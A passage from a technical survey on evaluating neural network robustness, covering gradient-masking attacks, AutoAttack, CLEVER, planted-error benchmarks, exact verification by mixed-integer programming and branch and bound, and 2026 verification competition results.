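- The defence includes a step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative, or is numerically unstable. If the step changes its input only slightly, the attacker can run it as it is but treat it as the identity when computing gradients.
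- The defence transforms each input at random, so the gradient from one run may be misleading. The attacker averages gradients over many random transformations.
- The defence runs a long optimisation loop before classifying, and gradients passed back through the loop vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient bypasses the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

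*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) also used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients. SPSA shifts all coordinates of the input at once by a small random amount, shifts them by the same amount the other way, and compares the two margins. Averaging many comparisons gives a direction to move in. Because the shifts have a definite size, SPSA can get past a rounding step where the derivative is zero. The table gives the accuracy remaining under a weaker and a stronger attack. A transfer attack finds adversarial images for another network, here often the undefended one, and tries them on the defended network. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

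| Defence | Data and radius | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% (transfer) | 0% (SPSA) |
| Learned denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% (transfer) | 0% (PGD on denoiser and classifier together) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% (transfer) | 1% (averaged gradients) |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards likelier ones | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% (transfer) | 10% (SPSA) |

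Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a network's true and measured vulnerability its obscurity to the attack. Measured by accuracy, this gap is the accuracy under attack minus the true robust accuracy. The SPSA results are evidence against the premise that other adversaries rely on gradients. They also make agreement between restarts weaker evidence, because restarts can agree when none of them makes progress.

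For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, however, both papers support Mądry and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masked gradients and did not invalidate the published accuracy. Uesato and colleagues trained such a network themselves, and it kept 47 percent accuracy under PGD and 51 percent under SPSA. For only 0.2 percent of the images, SPSA fooled the network where PGD had failed. They call this "far from conclusive" but consistent with PGD being close to optimal.

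Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's weights do better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not make attacks more successful.

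Each of the five signs shows that the gradient attack has missed something it should have found, but the attack can also miss something when none of them appears. The modified running example with p = 1/1,000,000 would most likely show none of them, even with 100,000 random samples. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that treating the list as a sufficient test had become a trend. They argue that it can't be sufficient, because the signs don't cover every existing case.

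### Ensembles of attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of PGD to the cross-entropy loss and the fixed step size. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 200 higher, the wrong class has a probability of about 10^−87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, and PGD does not move. Dividing all scores by 100 reduces the difference to 2, which makes the gradient nonzero again without changing any prediction. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 79.67 percent under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22 percent under other attacks. Descending on the margin avoids this failure unless the scores are extremely small or large.

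Their replacement, Auto-PGD, chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the radius and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best value has stalled, it halves the step and continues from the best point found so far. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each input:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss
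- Auto-PGD on a version of the margin that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the class scores

An input counts as broken if any of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers, all without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of PGD and gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

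Gradient attacks can miss errors that a random search finds. On an MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, the best gradient attack in an ensemble of four attacks reduced accuracy to 90.57 percent, whereas Square Attack, a random search, reduced it to 88.56 percent on its own, a difference of about 200 images. All four attacks together reduced it to 88.50 percent. The original paper had reported 89.62 percent, so its evaluation had also missed errors that the random search found.

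The lowest of several upper bounds on robust accuracy is still an upper bound, so an ensemble of incomplete attacks gives better evidence but remains incomplete. Combining diverse attacks helps because they fail on different networks. Each of the four attacks in AutoAttack did much worse than the best attack on at least one network. The largest gap in remaining accuracy was 12 points for Auto-PGD on the scale-free margin and 89 points for Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. All four may still fail on the same input. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, also allows for stronger attacks by listing the best known accuracy of each network beside the figure from AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

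A certificate can show that an attack's estimate of robust accuracy is close to the true value. One of the 49 networks, trained for certification on MNIST, has a proved robust accuracy of at least 93.32 percent. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96 percent, so the attack missed errors on at most 0.64 percent of the images. The attack result alone would not show how close the estimate was.

### Errors planted where attacks miss them

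Measuring how often an attack misses an error requires networks with errors at known places. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides networks with such planted errors to test verifiers. If a verifier reports that it has proved robustness around an input with a planted error, it must be wrong.

Researchers trained 26 small networks on random synthetic data with 10 to 75 input values. These included fully connected networks, convolutional networks and two vision transformers. For each network, they planted ten adversarial examples near corners of the perturbation sets, where almost every coordinate changes by nearly the full radius. One part of the training loss made the network misclassify the planted inputs by a small margin. The other part was adversarial training, which removed errors that PGD could find elsewhere in the set. They then attacked every network with AutoAttack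 and with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each of 5,000 steps. Of the 260 planted examples, 206 passed the tests and stayed in the benchmark, including all 20 in the vision transformers.

These 206 examples show that the maxima PGD reaches are not always representative. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack also missed these examples, so they don't refute the conjecture that other gradient attacks do no better than PGD. The conjecture could therefore be true of a network that is not robust.

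The benchmark cannot measure how common such errors are in ordinary networks, because it includes only the examples that attacks missed. Hiding the errors also required special training, in which each step used perturbations from up to 300 recent rounds. When training used only the latest perturbation, as ordinary adversarial training does, no planted error stayed hidden in the convolutional networks tested.

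Neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT, two verifiers that use branch and bound, proved robustness or found an error in any of the 20 vision transformer cases within 100 seconds. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, wrongly reported that it had proved robustness in 19 of them. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with an external solver, but the cause remains unknown. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also reported false results on convolutional networks with average pooling, because both used a software library that treated pooling windows as if they never overlapped or left gaps. The library's developers have since corrected it. The fourth verifier, PyRAT, reported no false results but does not support the vision transformers.

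Verifiers still often run an attack first because it takes much less computation than a proof, and start the proof only if the attack finds nothing. Zhou and colleagues describe PGD and AutoAttack as among the strongest and most common attacks in verifiers and in the literature. Evaluations from 2026, including those by Melis and colleagues and by Scionis and colleagues, also use attacks for the upper bound.

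### CLEVER and the estimated slope

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to measure robustness without any attack. Their score, CLEVER, estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It starts from a theorem. Suppose the correct class leads class j by g_j at the clean input, and within radius R this lead changes by at most L_j per unit of distance. There is then no adversarial example closer than

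min(R, the smallest g_j / L_j over all wrong classes j).

In the running example with c = 3, the lead at x = 0 is 1 and the steepest slope is 3, so the theorem rules out errors closer than 1/3. The nearest error is at distance 5/6.

The theorem needs the true maximum slope, which is hard to compute for a large network. CLEVER instead computes gradients at random points and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest ones. This distribution has a finite upper end, which CLEVER uses as its estimate of the maximum slope. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) therefore presents CLEVER as an estimation method.

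The modified running example with p = 1/1,000,000 shows how the estimate can fail. Its steepest slope is 750,000, but in a sample of 10,000 random points, there is a 99 percent chance that every slope is 0 or 0.6 in size. An estimate of 0.6 gives a distance of 1/0.6, about 1.67, which the formula caps at the sampled radius of 1. The score then suggests that the whole interval is safe, although the network is wrong at x = −1.

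*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how to cause this failure in any network. Rounding each input value to one of 255 levels before classification hardly changes the predictions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant. The theorem doesn't apply to a function with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a narrow ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, the sampled gradients will almost certainly all be zero. Goodfellow points out that CLEVER only estimates a bound and so doesn't guarantee one.

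*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids one source of vanishing gradients, and samples so many points that it is likely to escape a masked region. The paper treats rounding as a separate case. This is a reasonable answer for common forms of masking, but sampling still gives no upper limit on the slope between the sampled points. The CLEVER score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, whereas even a poor attack gives a valid upper bound.

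### When gradient descent provably finds the worst case

For some networks, gradient descent provably finds the worst case. The simplest example is a network in which every ReLU is stable over the perturbation set, so each class score is linear there. The sign of each gradient coordinate then never changes, so PGD moves every pixel by α per step until it reaches the edge of its range. This takes at most 2ε/α steps, rounded up. With a radius of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, eight steps are enough from any start.

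The attack must, however, run once for each wrong class, minimising the correct class's lead over that class. The margin is the smallest of these leads, and the smallest of several linear functions can have several local minima, so minimising the margin directly could miss the worst case. If the limit is on Euclidean distance instead, and a linear classifier has two classes and decision function f(x) = w · x + b, the nearest point on the boundary is at distance |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Serban and colleagues describe DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear, applies this formula, and repeats from the new point. Each step is exact only if the network is linear.

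A more general case is a lead that is convex over the perturbation set, which for an attacker who maximises the negative of the lead means a concave objective. Every local minimum is then a global one. A standard theorem covers T projected steps along the gradient itself, rather than its sign, with a fixed step size α. The lowest value found exceeds the true minimum by at most

D² / (2αT) + αG² / 2,

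where D is an upper limit on the distance from the start to a minimum and G is an upper limit on the length of the gradient. Subtracting this amount from the lowest value found gives a lower bound on the minimum, so here the attack produces its own certificate.

The network's margin, |x − 0.3| on [−1, 1], is convex, with G = 1 and D at most 2. With α = 0.02 and 10,000 steps, the formula guarantees a margin within 0.02 of the minimum, which is zero. With α = 0.1 and a start at 0.05, the attack visits 0.15 and 0.25 and then alternates between 0.35 and 0.25, so its best margin stays at 0.05 however long it runs. As Croce and Hein point out, a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. Steps that shrink towards zero slowly enough for their sum to grow without bound bring the margin arbitrarily close to zero, but the attack may never land exactly on 0.3, the only adversarial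 example.

Uesato and colleagues cite a proof that SPSA converges to the global minimum under certain conditions, but note that these conditions don't hold exactly for their attacks. Even where they do hold, convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, so failing to find an adversarial example after a finite number of steps doesn't prove that none exists.

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the lead over a wrong class is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant. Each hidden unit is a convex function of the input, so the lead is convex if none of the weights in the sum is negative. The network with margin |x − 0.3| meets this condition, since both weights in its sum are 1.

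In the running example the weights are −0.6 and −c, so the margin is concave and its minimum lies at an end of the interval. When the margin is concave on a box, an attack that checks every corner is complete. An interval has two corners, but a box over 784 pixels has 2^784, about 10^236. Training generally produces weights of both signs, so the margin is usually neither convex nor concave, and its minimum may lie inside the box, where units change phase.

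## Exact search by mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

The margin of a ReLU network can have many local minima, but it is linear over any region where no unit changes phase between active and inactive. If we fix the phase of every unit, finding the lowest margin becomes a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers find the exact minimum or show that no input fits the chosen phases. With n unstable units there are at most 2^n patterns of phases, so solving one linear program per pattern finds the worst case in a finite number of steps. Exact verifiers reach the same answer while skipping most of the patterns.

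### Linear constraints for ReLUs and max-pooling

Tjeng and colleagues write the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, stands for the phase. Four inequalities connect the three variables:

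y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, then y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·a force y = 0, and y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, then y ≥ z and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) force y = z, and y ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore have the same solutions as y = max(z, 0). A stable unit is already linear, so it needs no binary variable.

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs x_1, …, x_m. It needs one binary variable a_i per input, and exactly one of them must be 1. For every i, the constraints are

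y ≥ x_i and y ≤ x_i + (1 − a_i)(U_i − l_i),

where l_i is the lower bound on x_i and U_i is the highest upper bound among the other inputs. If a_i = 1, y equals x_i, which is possible only if x_i is the largest input. If a_i = 0, the extra term makes the upper limit on y too loose to matter. An input that can never be the largest needs no variable. If three inputs have the ranges 0 to 1, 0.5 to 2 and −1 to 0.4, for example, we can drop the one that never exceeds 0.4, because another is always at least 0.5.

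The program must also include the perturbation set as constraints. A limit on the change to each pixel and a limit on the sum of absolute changes can both be written as linear inequalities. A limit on the Euclidean length of the change adds a quadratic inequality, which many solvers accept.

The bounds l and u largely determine how long the solver takes. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them by interval arithmetic, which adds up the extreme values of each term. They then solve slower linear programs only for units whose input could still have either sign. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 such units remained at a radius of 0.1. These units allow almost 3 × 10^36 on/off patterns, but the solver averaged fewer than two subproblems and 3.5 seconds in total per image. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the perturbation set, the averages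 rose to 650 subproblems and 58 seconds.

### One split solves the running example

In the running example, let y₁ = relu(x) and y₂ = relu(−x − 0.5). The margin on [−1, 1] is then 1 − 0.6y₁ − c·y₂. Both units are unstable, which gives four activation patterns.

| y₁ | y₂ | Inputs that fit | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | none | – |
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | 0.4, at x = 1 |
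| inactive | active | −1 to −0.5 | 1 − 0.5c, at x = −1 |
| inactive | inactive | −0.5 to 0 | 1 |

The lowest entry is 0.4 for c = 1 and −0.5 for c = 3. The single split at x = 0 that settled c = 1 above also settles c = 3, and it gives the same minima with less work.

| Part | Bound for c = 1 | Bound for c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interval | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Left half, where y₁ = 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
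| Right half, where y₂ = 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lower of the two halves | 0.4 | −0.5 |

On either side of 0 only one unit can be active, so the bounds on the two halves are exact.

A mixed-integer solver usually starts from a tighter bound. It lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The output of a ReLU can then lie anywhere between the ReLU and the straight line joining its values at l and u, which together enclose a triangle. In the running example, this relaxation is exact without any split because the margin is lowest at an end of the interval, where the line and the ReLU meet.

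For most networks, the relaxation alone is not enough. For example, the margin 0.2 + |x| − 0.3 relu(x + 0.5) on the same interval has a true minimum of 0.05, at x = 0. The relaxation allows relu(x + 0.5) to be 0.75 there instead of 0.5, so its bound is −0.025, which does not prove that the margin is positive. Splitting the interval at x = −0.5, where the unit changes phase, gives a bound of 0.05 on the right part and at least 0.7 on the left, so the margin is positive on the whole interval.

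### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats such splits until nothing is left to examine. In the version below, U is the lowest margin found so far and τ is the tolerance.

```
U ← lowest margin that an attack finds in S
parts ← {S}
while parts is not empty:
    remove a part P and compute a lower bound L on its margins
    run the network on the input that produced L; lower U if possible
    if L < U − τ: split P in two and add both to parts
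return U and the input that attains it
```

The search discards a part only if no margin in it is more than τ below U, the smallest margin found so far. When the search ends, U is therefore within τ of the worst-case margin. If the question is only whether the network is robust, the search can discard every part whose lower bound is positive and stop as soon as U is zero or less.

For the search to be complete, every bound has to be sound. If a bound is too high, the search may discard a part that contains an adversarial example and report a false proof, whereas a bound that is too low only slows the search. Splitting doesn't always improve a bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* with α,β-CROWN, which chooses new slopes for its relaxation after every split. On one MNIST network, the bound fell at some step on about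 28 percent of the paths through the search. The new bound is still sound, and a verifier can avoid the loss by keeping the bound from before the split, which still holds for each part.

The splits must also end in parts that the verifier can solve exactly. For a ReLU network this happens after at most n splits along any path, when every unstable unit has a fixed phase. The algorithm that Ren and colleagues describe stops and returns "not robust" if it reaches a part where all phases are fixed and the bound is still negative. This is correct only if the bound accounts for which inputs the phases allow. Suppose the margin is 0.1 + relu(x − 0.3) + relu(0.3 − x), which is never below 0.1. If the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, the margin is x − 0.2. That formula falls to −1.2 over the whole interval, but these phases allow only x ≥ 0.3, where it is at least 0.1.

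Finally, the search needs a stopping rule that it eventually meets. If the search solves the smallest parts exactly, it empties the list of parts after finitely many splits, even for τ = 0. A time limit breaks this guarantee. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that users can get more answers by waiting longer.

### Attacks inside the search

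An attack is useful here even without a guarantee of its own, because any margin it finds is a valid upper bound U. In the running example with c = 3, suppose PGD gets stuck at 0.4. After the split, the bound on the left half is −0.5, so the search can't discard that half. The input that produced this bound is x = −1, and running the network on it confirms that it is an adversarial example that PGD missed.

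The input suggested by the relaxation is often not adversarial, because the relaxation allows behavior that the network doesn't show at that input. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such an input a spurious counterexample. The search then has to split the problem into smaller parts. A plain search examines these parts in the order it created them, but the paper's method prefers parts with very negative bounds and parts that result from many splits, where a negative bound is less likely to come from the relaxation alone. It also spends some time on less promising parts, so that a misleading bound doesn't dominate the search.

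On 552 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new search order made verification up to 24.7 times faster than the existing verifiers in the comparison. The order matters most when the network has an error, because the search can stop at the first adversarial example. If the network is robust, the search must prove every part robust, whatever the order.

### Reluplex and the nearest adversarial example

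Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to ReLUs. It first treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables that may violate the ReLU relation. It then fixes these violations one at a time, and splits on the phase of a unit only if repeated fixes to that unit fail.

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to find the nearest adversarial examples for a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, then studied why their gradient attack had missed them. Gradient descent converged to the nearest adversarial example if it started a small step from the original image in that example's direction, but taking random steps first helped little. When the attack did badly for one target class on an image, it often did badly for the others, so nine attacks on one image are weaker evidence than nine independent attacks.

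They used the same method to test adversarial training. For 35 pairs of image and target class, Reluplex finished on both the ordinary network and an adversarially trained copy. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.039 on the ordinary network and 0.165 on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore moved the nearest adversarial examples about four times as far away on average, and did not merely hide them from gradient attacks. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training, by an average of 13 percent.

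### How many errors PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues' solver found minimum distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, which made it possible to check whole test sets. For an MNIST network trained to withstand changes of 0.1 per pixel, it found an adversarial example for 4.38 percent of the 10,000 test images and certified all the others. Checking the set took about ten hours on eight processors. PGD found errors for 4.11 percent of the images, so it missed 27 of those the solver found.

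The table compares this network with three others of the same design, each trained for a larger radius. The error rates include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, but the last column excludes these images.

| Radius | Wrong without attack | Wrong under PGD | Truly not robust | Images PGD missed | Share of attackable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 | 11% |
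| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 | 43% |

At 0.4, PGD missed more than 40% of the correctly classified images that have an adversarial example. It was much more likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the perturbation set, in which case only a small region of the set contains any. The exact solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded.

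The networks in the table are small, and their training made them easy to verify. The same architecture trained on PGD examples averaged 546 unstable units instead of 121, and took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, also trained to be easy to verify, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31 percent of the images.

### Why no method is fast on every network

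Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a claimed adversarial example by running the network on it. The proof that it is as hard as any problem in NP starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "p or not q or r", is true.

Turn each variable into an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and let the margin be a sum of two kinds of terms:

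- For each clause, a ReLU that outputs 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. For "p or not q or r", this is relu(1 − p − (1 − q) − r).
- For each variable p, the term relu(p) − relu(2p − 1), which is the distance from p to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

No term is negative. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the margin there is zero, which counts as an error. If no assignment does, the margin is at least 1 everywhere. In that case, rounding every input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause. If rounding moves that clause's three variables by d₁, d₂ and d₃, the clause's ReLU outputs at least 1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃ at the original input, and the distance terms add at least d₁ + d₂ + d₃, so these terms sum to at least 1. The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution.

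The problem remains hard even if the attack only has to come within a fixed tolerance of the worst case. The worst-case margin is either 0 or at least 1, so an attack that is optimal within 0.4 would return a margin of at most 0.4 if the formula has a solution and at least 1 otherwise. It would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, which no attack can do in polynomial time on all networks unless P = NP. Multiplying the margin by 1,000 extends the argument to a tolerance of 400.

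Approximating the distance to the nearest error is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest sum of absolute input changes that causes an error to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9.

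These theorems concern the hardest networks of each size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 100 networks that similarly encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing tools solved all of them within a total time budget of under three hours.

### What exact solvers handled in 2026

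In VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, the organisers run every tool on equally priced hardware. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A claimed counterexample counts only if it works when the organisers run the network themselves. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with bounds computed quickly on graphics processors, came first. It proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182, so it solved 94 percent of the track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

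The table gives the best result by any single tool on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Networks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million parameters | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
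| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, mostly limited to −1 and 1 | 36 of 45 |
| Hard cases from certified training | six convolutional networks | 38 of 60 |

The Reluplex paper introduced the ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days or did not finish. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In the traffic sign benchmark, all 36 solved problems had counterexamples, and no tool proved any network robust.

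The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few units unstable. α,β-CROWN took about 9 to 26 seconds on 15 of the 18 VGG-16 problems and more than 1,000 seconds on the other three. The hard cases at the bottom of the table involve small images. The benchmark's author ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems for six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, and 5 percent timed out. For one network trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 14 percent timed out.

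One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then computes bounds on the whole perturbation set without splitting it. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. So a gradient attack is enough on most of the problems where any tool can find a counterexample, and the splitting in branch and bound mainly helps with proofs.

The exception was a new version of SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted errors. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The tool n2v found 14 although it also relies on PGD for its attacks, so the attack settings matter. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have helped their tool, but α,β-CROWN also gave its only wrong answer of the competition on this benchmark.

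### Attention with sparsemax

Attention does not fit into a mixed-integer linear program, because of the curved softmax and, in self-attention, the product of query and key. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, removed the curve by training transformers with sparsemax, which turns scores into weights in four steps:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k · (k-th score) is greater than the sum of the k highest scores.
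3. Compute the threshold t = (sum of the k highest scores − 1) / k.
4. Give each token the weight max(score − t, 0).

With scores of 0 and 0.5, k is 2 and t is −0.25, so the sparsemax weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Softmax gives 0.38 and 0.62. With scores of 0 and 1.1, sparsemax gives weights of 0 and 1, whereas softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

Sparsemax is piecewise linear, and binary variables can represent each step. To sort the scores, Liao and colleagues rearrange them with a table of binary variables that has a single 1 in every row and column, and require the result to be in decreasing order. Another binary variable for each position is 1 if the condition in step 2 holds there and 0 otherwise, so k is the sum of these variables. The threshold t satisfies k · t = (sum of the k highest scores) − 1, which contains a product of two variables. Step 4 is a ReLU. The products of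 queries with keys and of weights with values are also quadratic, so the result is a mixed-integer quadratic program.

The encoding is exact except for a small range of values. To represent "greater than", Liao and colleagues require the difference between the two sides in step 2 to be either at most 0 or at least a small constant, such as 10⁻⁶. The program excludes inputs for which the difference falls between these two values, so the solver would miss any adversarial example among them.

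The products also change how the search ends. Fixing all binary variables in a ReLU network leaves a linear program, but with products it leaves a quadratic problem that may have several local minima, so the solver also has to split the ranges of continuous variables. If two factors each range over an interval of width w, the usual linear relaxation of their product can be off by up to w²/4. Halving both ranges divides this maximum error by four, but repeated halving never makes it zero, so the solver stops at a small tolerance.

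The transformers in the experiments read ten time steps of 14 measurements each and predict whether a car will stay in its lane, leave it to the left or leave it to the right. The verified network had one layer with two attention heads, and its layer normalisation left out the division by the standard deviation, which is hard to bound. Its accuracy was 98.31 percent, slightly higher than the softmax version's 97.95 percent. Although the adversary could change only the last of the ten time steps, the program had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

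The solver needed an average of 2,367 seconds on five test inputs. Tightening the bounds on the sparsemax weights and trying small perturbations before larger ones reduced this to 223 seconds. Liao and colleagues then compared five transformers with five conventional networks of similar size on 20 inputs each, allowing the adversary to change the measurements by a total of 0.01. The solver proved robustness in all 100 checks of the conventional networks but in only 69 of the 100 checks of the transformers.

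These results do not cover transformers that already use softmax. Replacing softmax in a trained network would change its predictions, so the network has to be trained with sparsemax from the start.

### Softmax and general nonlinearities

With softmax, no finite number of splits produces parts that a linear program can solve exactly. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, a straight line through the end points of the exponential function lies up to 0.21 above the curve. Splitting the interval in half reduces the largest error to 0.07. Ten rounds of halving reduce it to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, but no number of rounds makes it zero.

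This can prevent the search from ending only if the worst-case margin m* is exactly zero. If m* is positive, the bounds eventually become tight enough to prove every part. If m* is negative, the adversarial examples fill a small region, and the search finds one once some part lies entirely inside that region, provided it eventually examines every part. Allowing a tolerance lets the search end when m* is zero too, so branch and bound on a softmax network is complete up to a tolerance, given enough time.

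The main obstacle is running time, since halving the range of every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image just once gives 2^3072 parts. GenBaB (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the method that α,β-CROWN uses for general nonlinearities, therefore splits the ranges of quantities inside the network. Softmax, for example, breaks down into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and products. If the input to one exponential ranges from 0 to 1, GenBaB can split that range at 0.5 and bound the exponential with a tighter pair of lines in each half.

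The only sensible place to split a ReLU is at 0, but a curved function has no such obvious point. GenBaB therefore computes a table of split points in advance, choosing those that make the relaxation as tight as possible, and looks them up during the search. It decides which quantity to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. The same method handles ReLUs, so it also works on networks that combine them with curved functions.

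### Exact answers and the exponential function

A different algorithm can decide robustness exactly, without a tolerance, for networks built only from additions, multiplications and comparisons. Alfred Tarski showed in the middle of the twentieth century that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers expressed in these terms. The sparsemax transformers belong to this class, but Tarski's method is far too slow to use on them.

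Tarski also asked whether such an algorithm still exists when statements may contain the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials in number theory, is true. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved that verification is decidable for networks with certain smooth activation functions if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. Tarski's problem was still open when they published.

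The consequences for practical verification are limited, because allowing a tolerance avoids the difficulty. But a tool that is complete for such networks without a tolerance would have to solve or get around a problem that logicians had not solved as of 2023.

### Vision transformers in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has included a vision transformer benchmark since 2023. It has two CIFAR-10 networks, one with two layers and one with three, each with three attention heads per layer and about 70,000 parameters. Their accuracy without an attack is about 60 percent. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, kept the networks this small because transformers are hard to verify. It also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The perturbation radius is 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can represent.

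Each network comes with 100 test images and a limit of 100 seconds per image. The team left out images for which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an error and images that a simple bound could certify. No tool found an adversarial example for any of the remaining images in 2026.

| Tool | Proved robust, of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
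| n2v | 20 |

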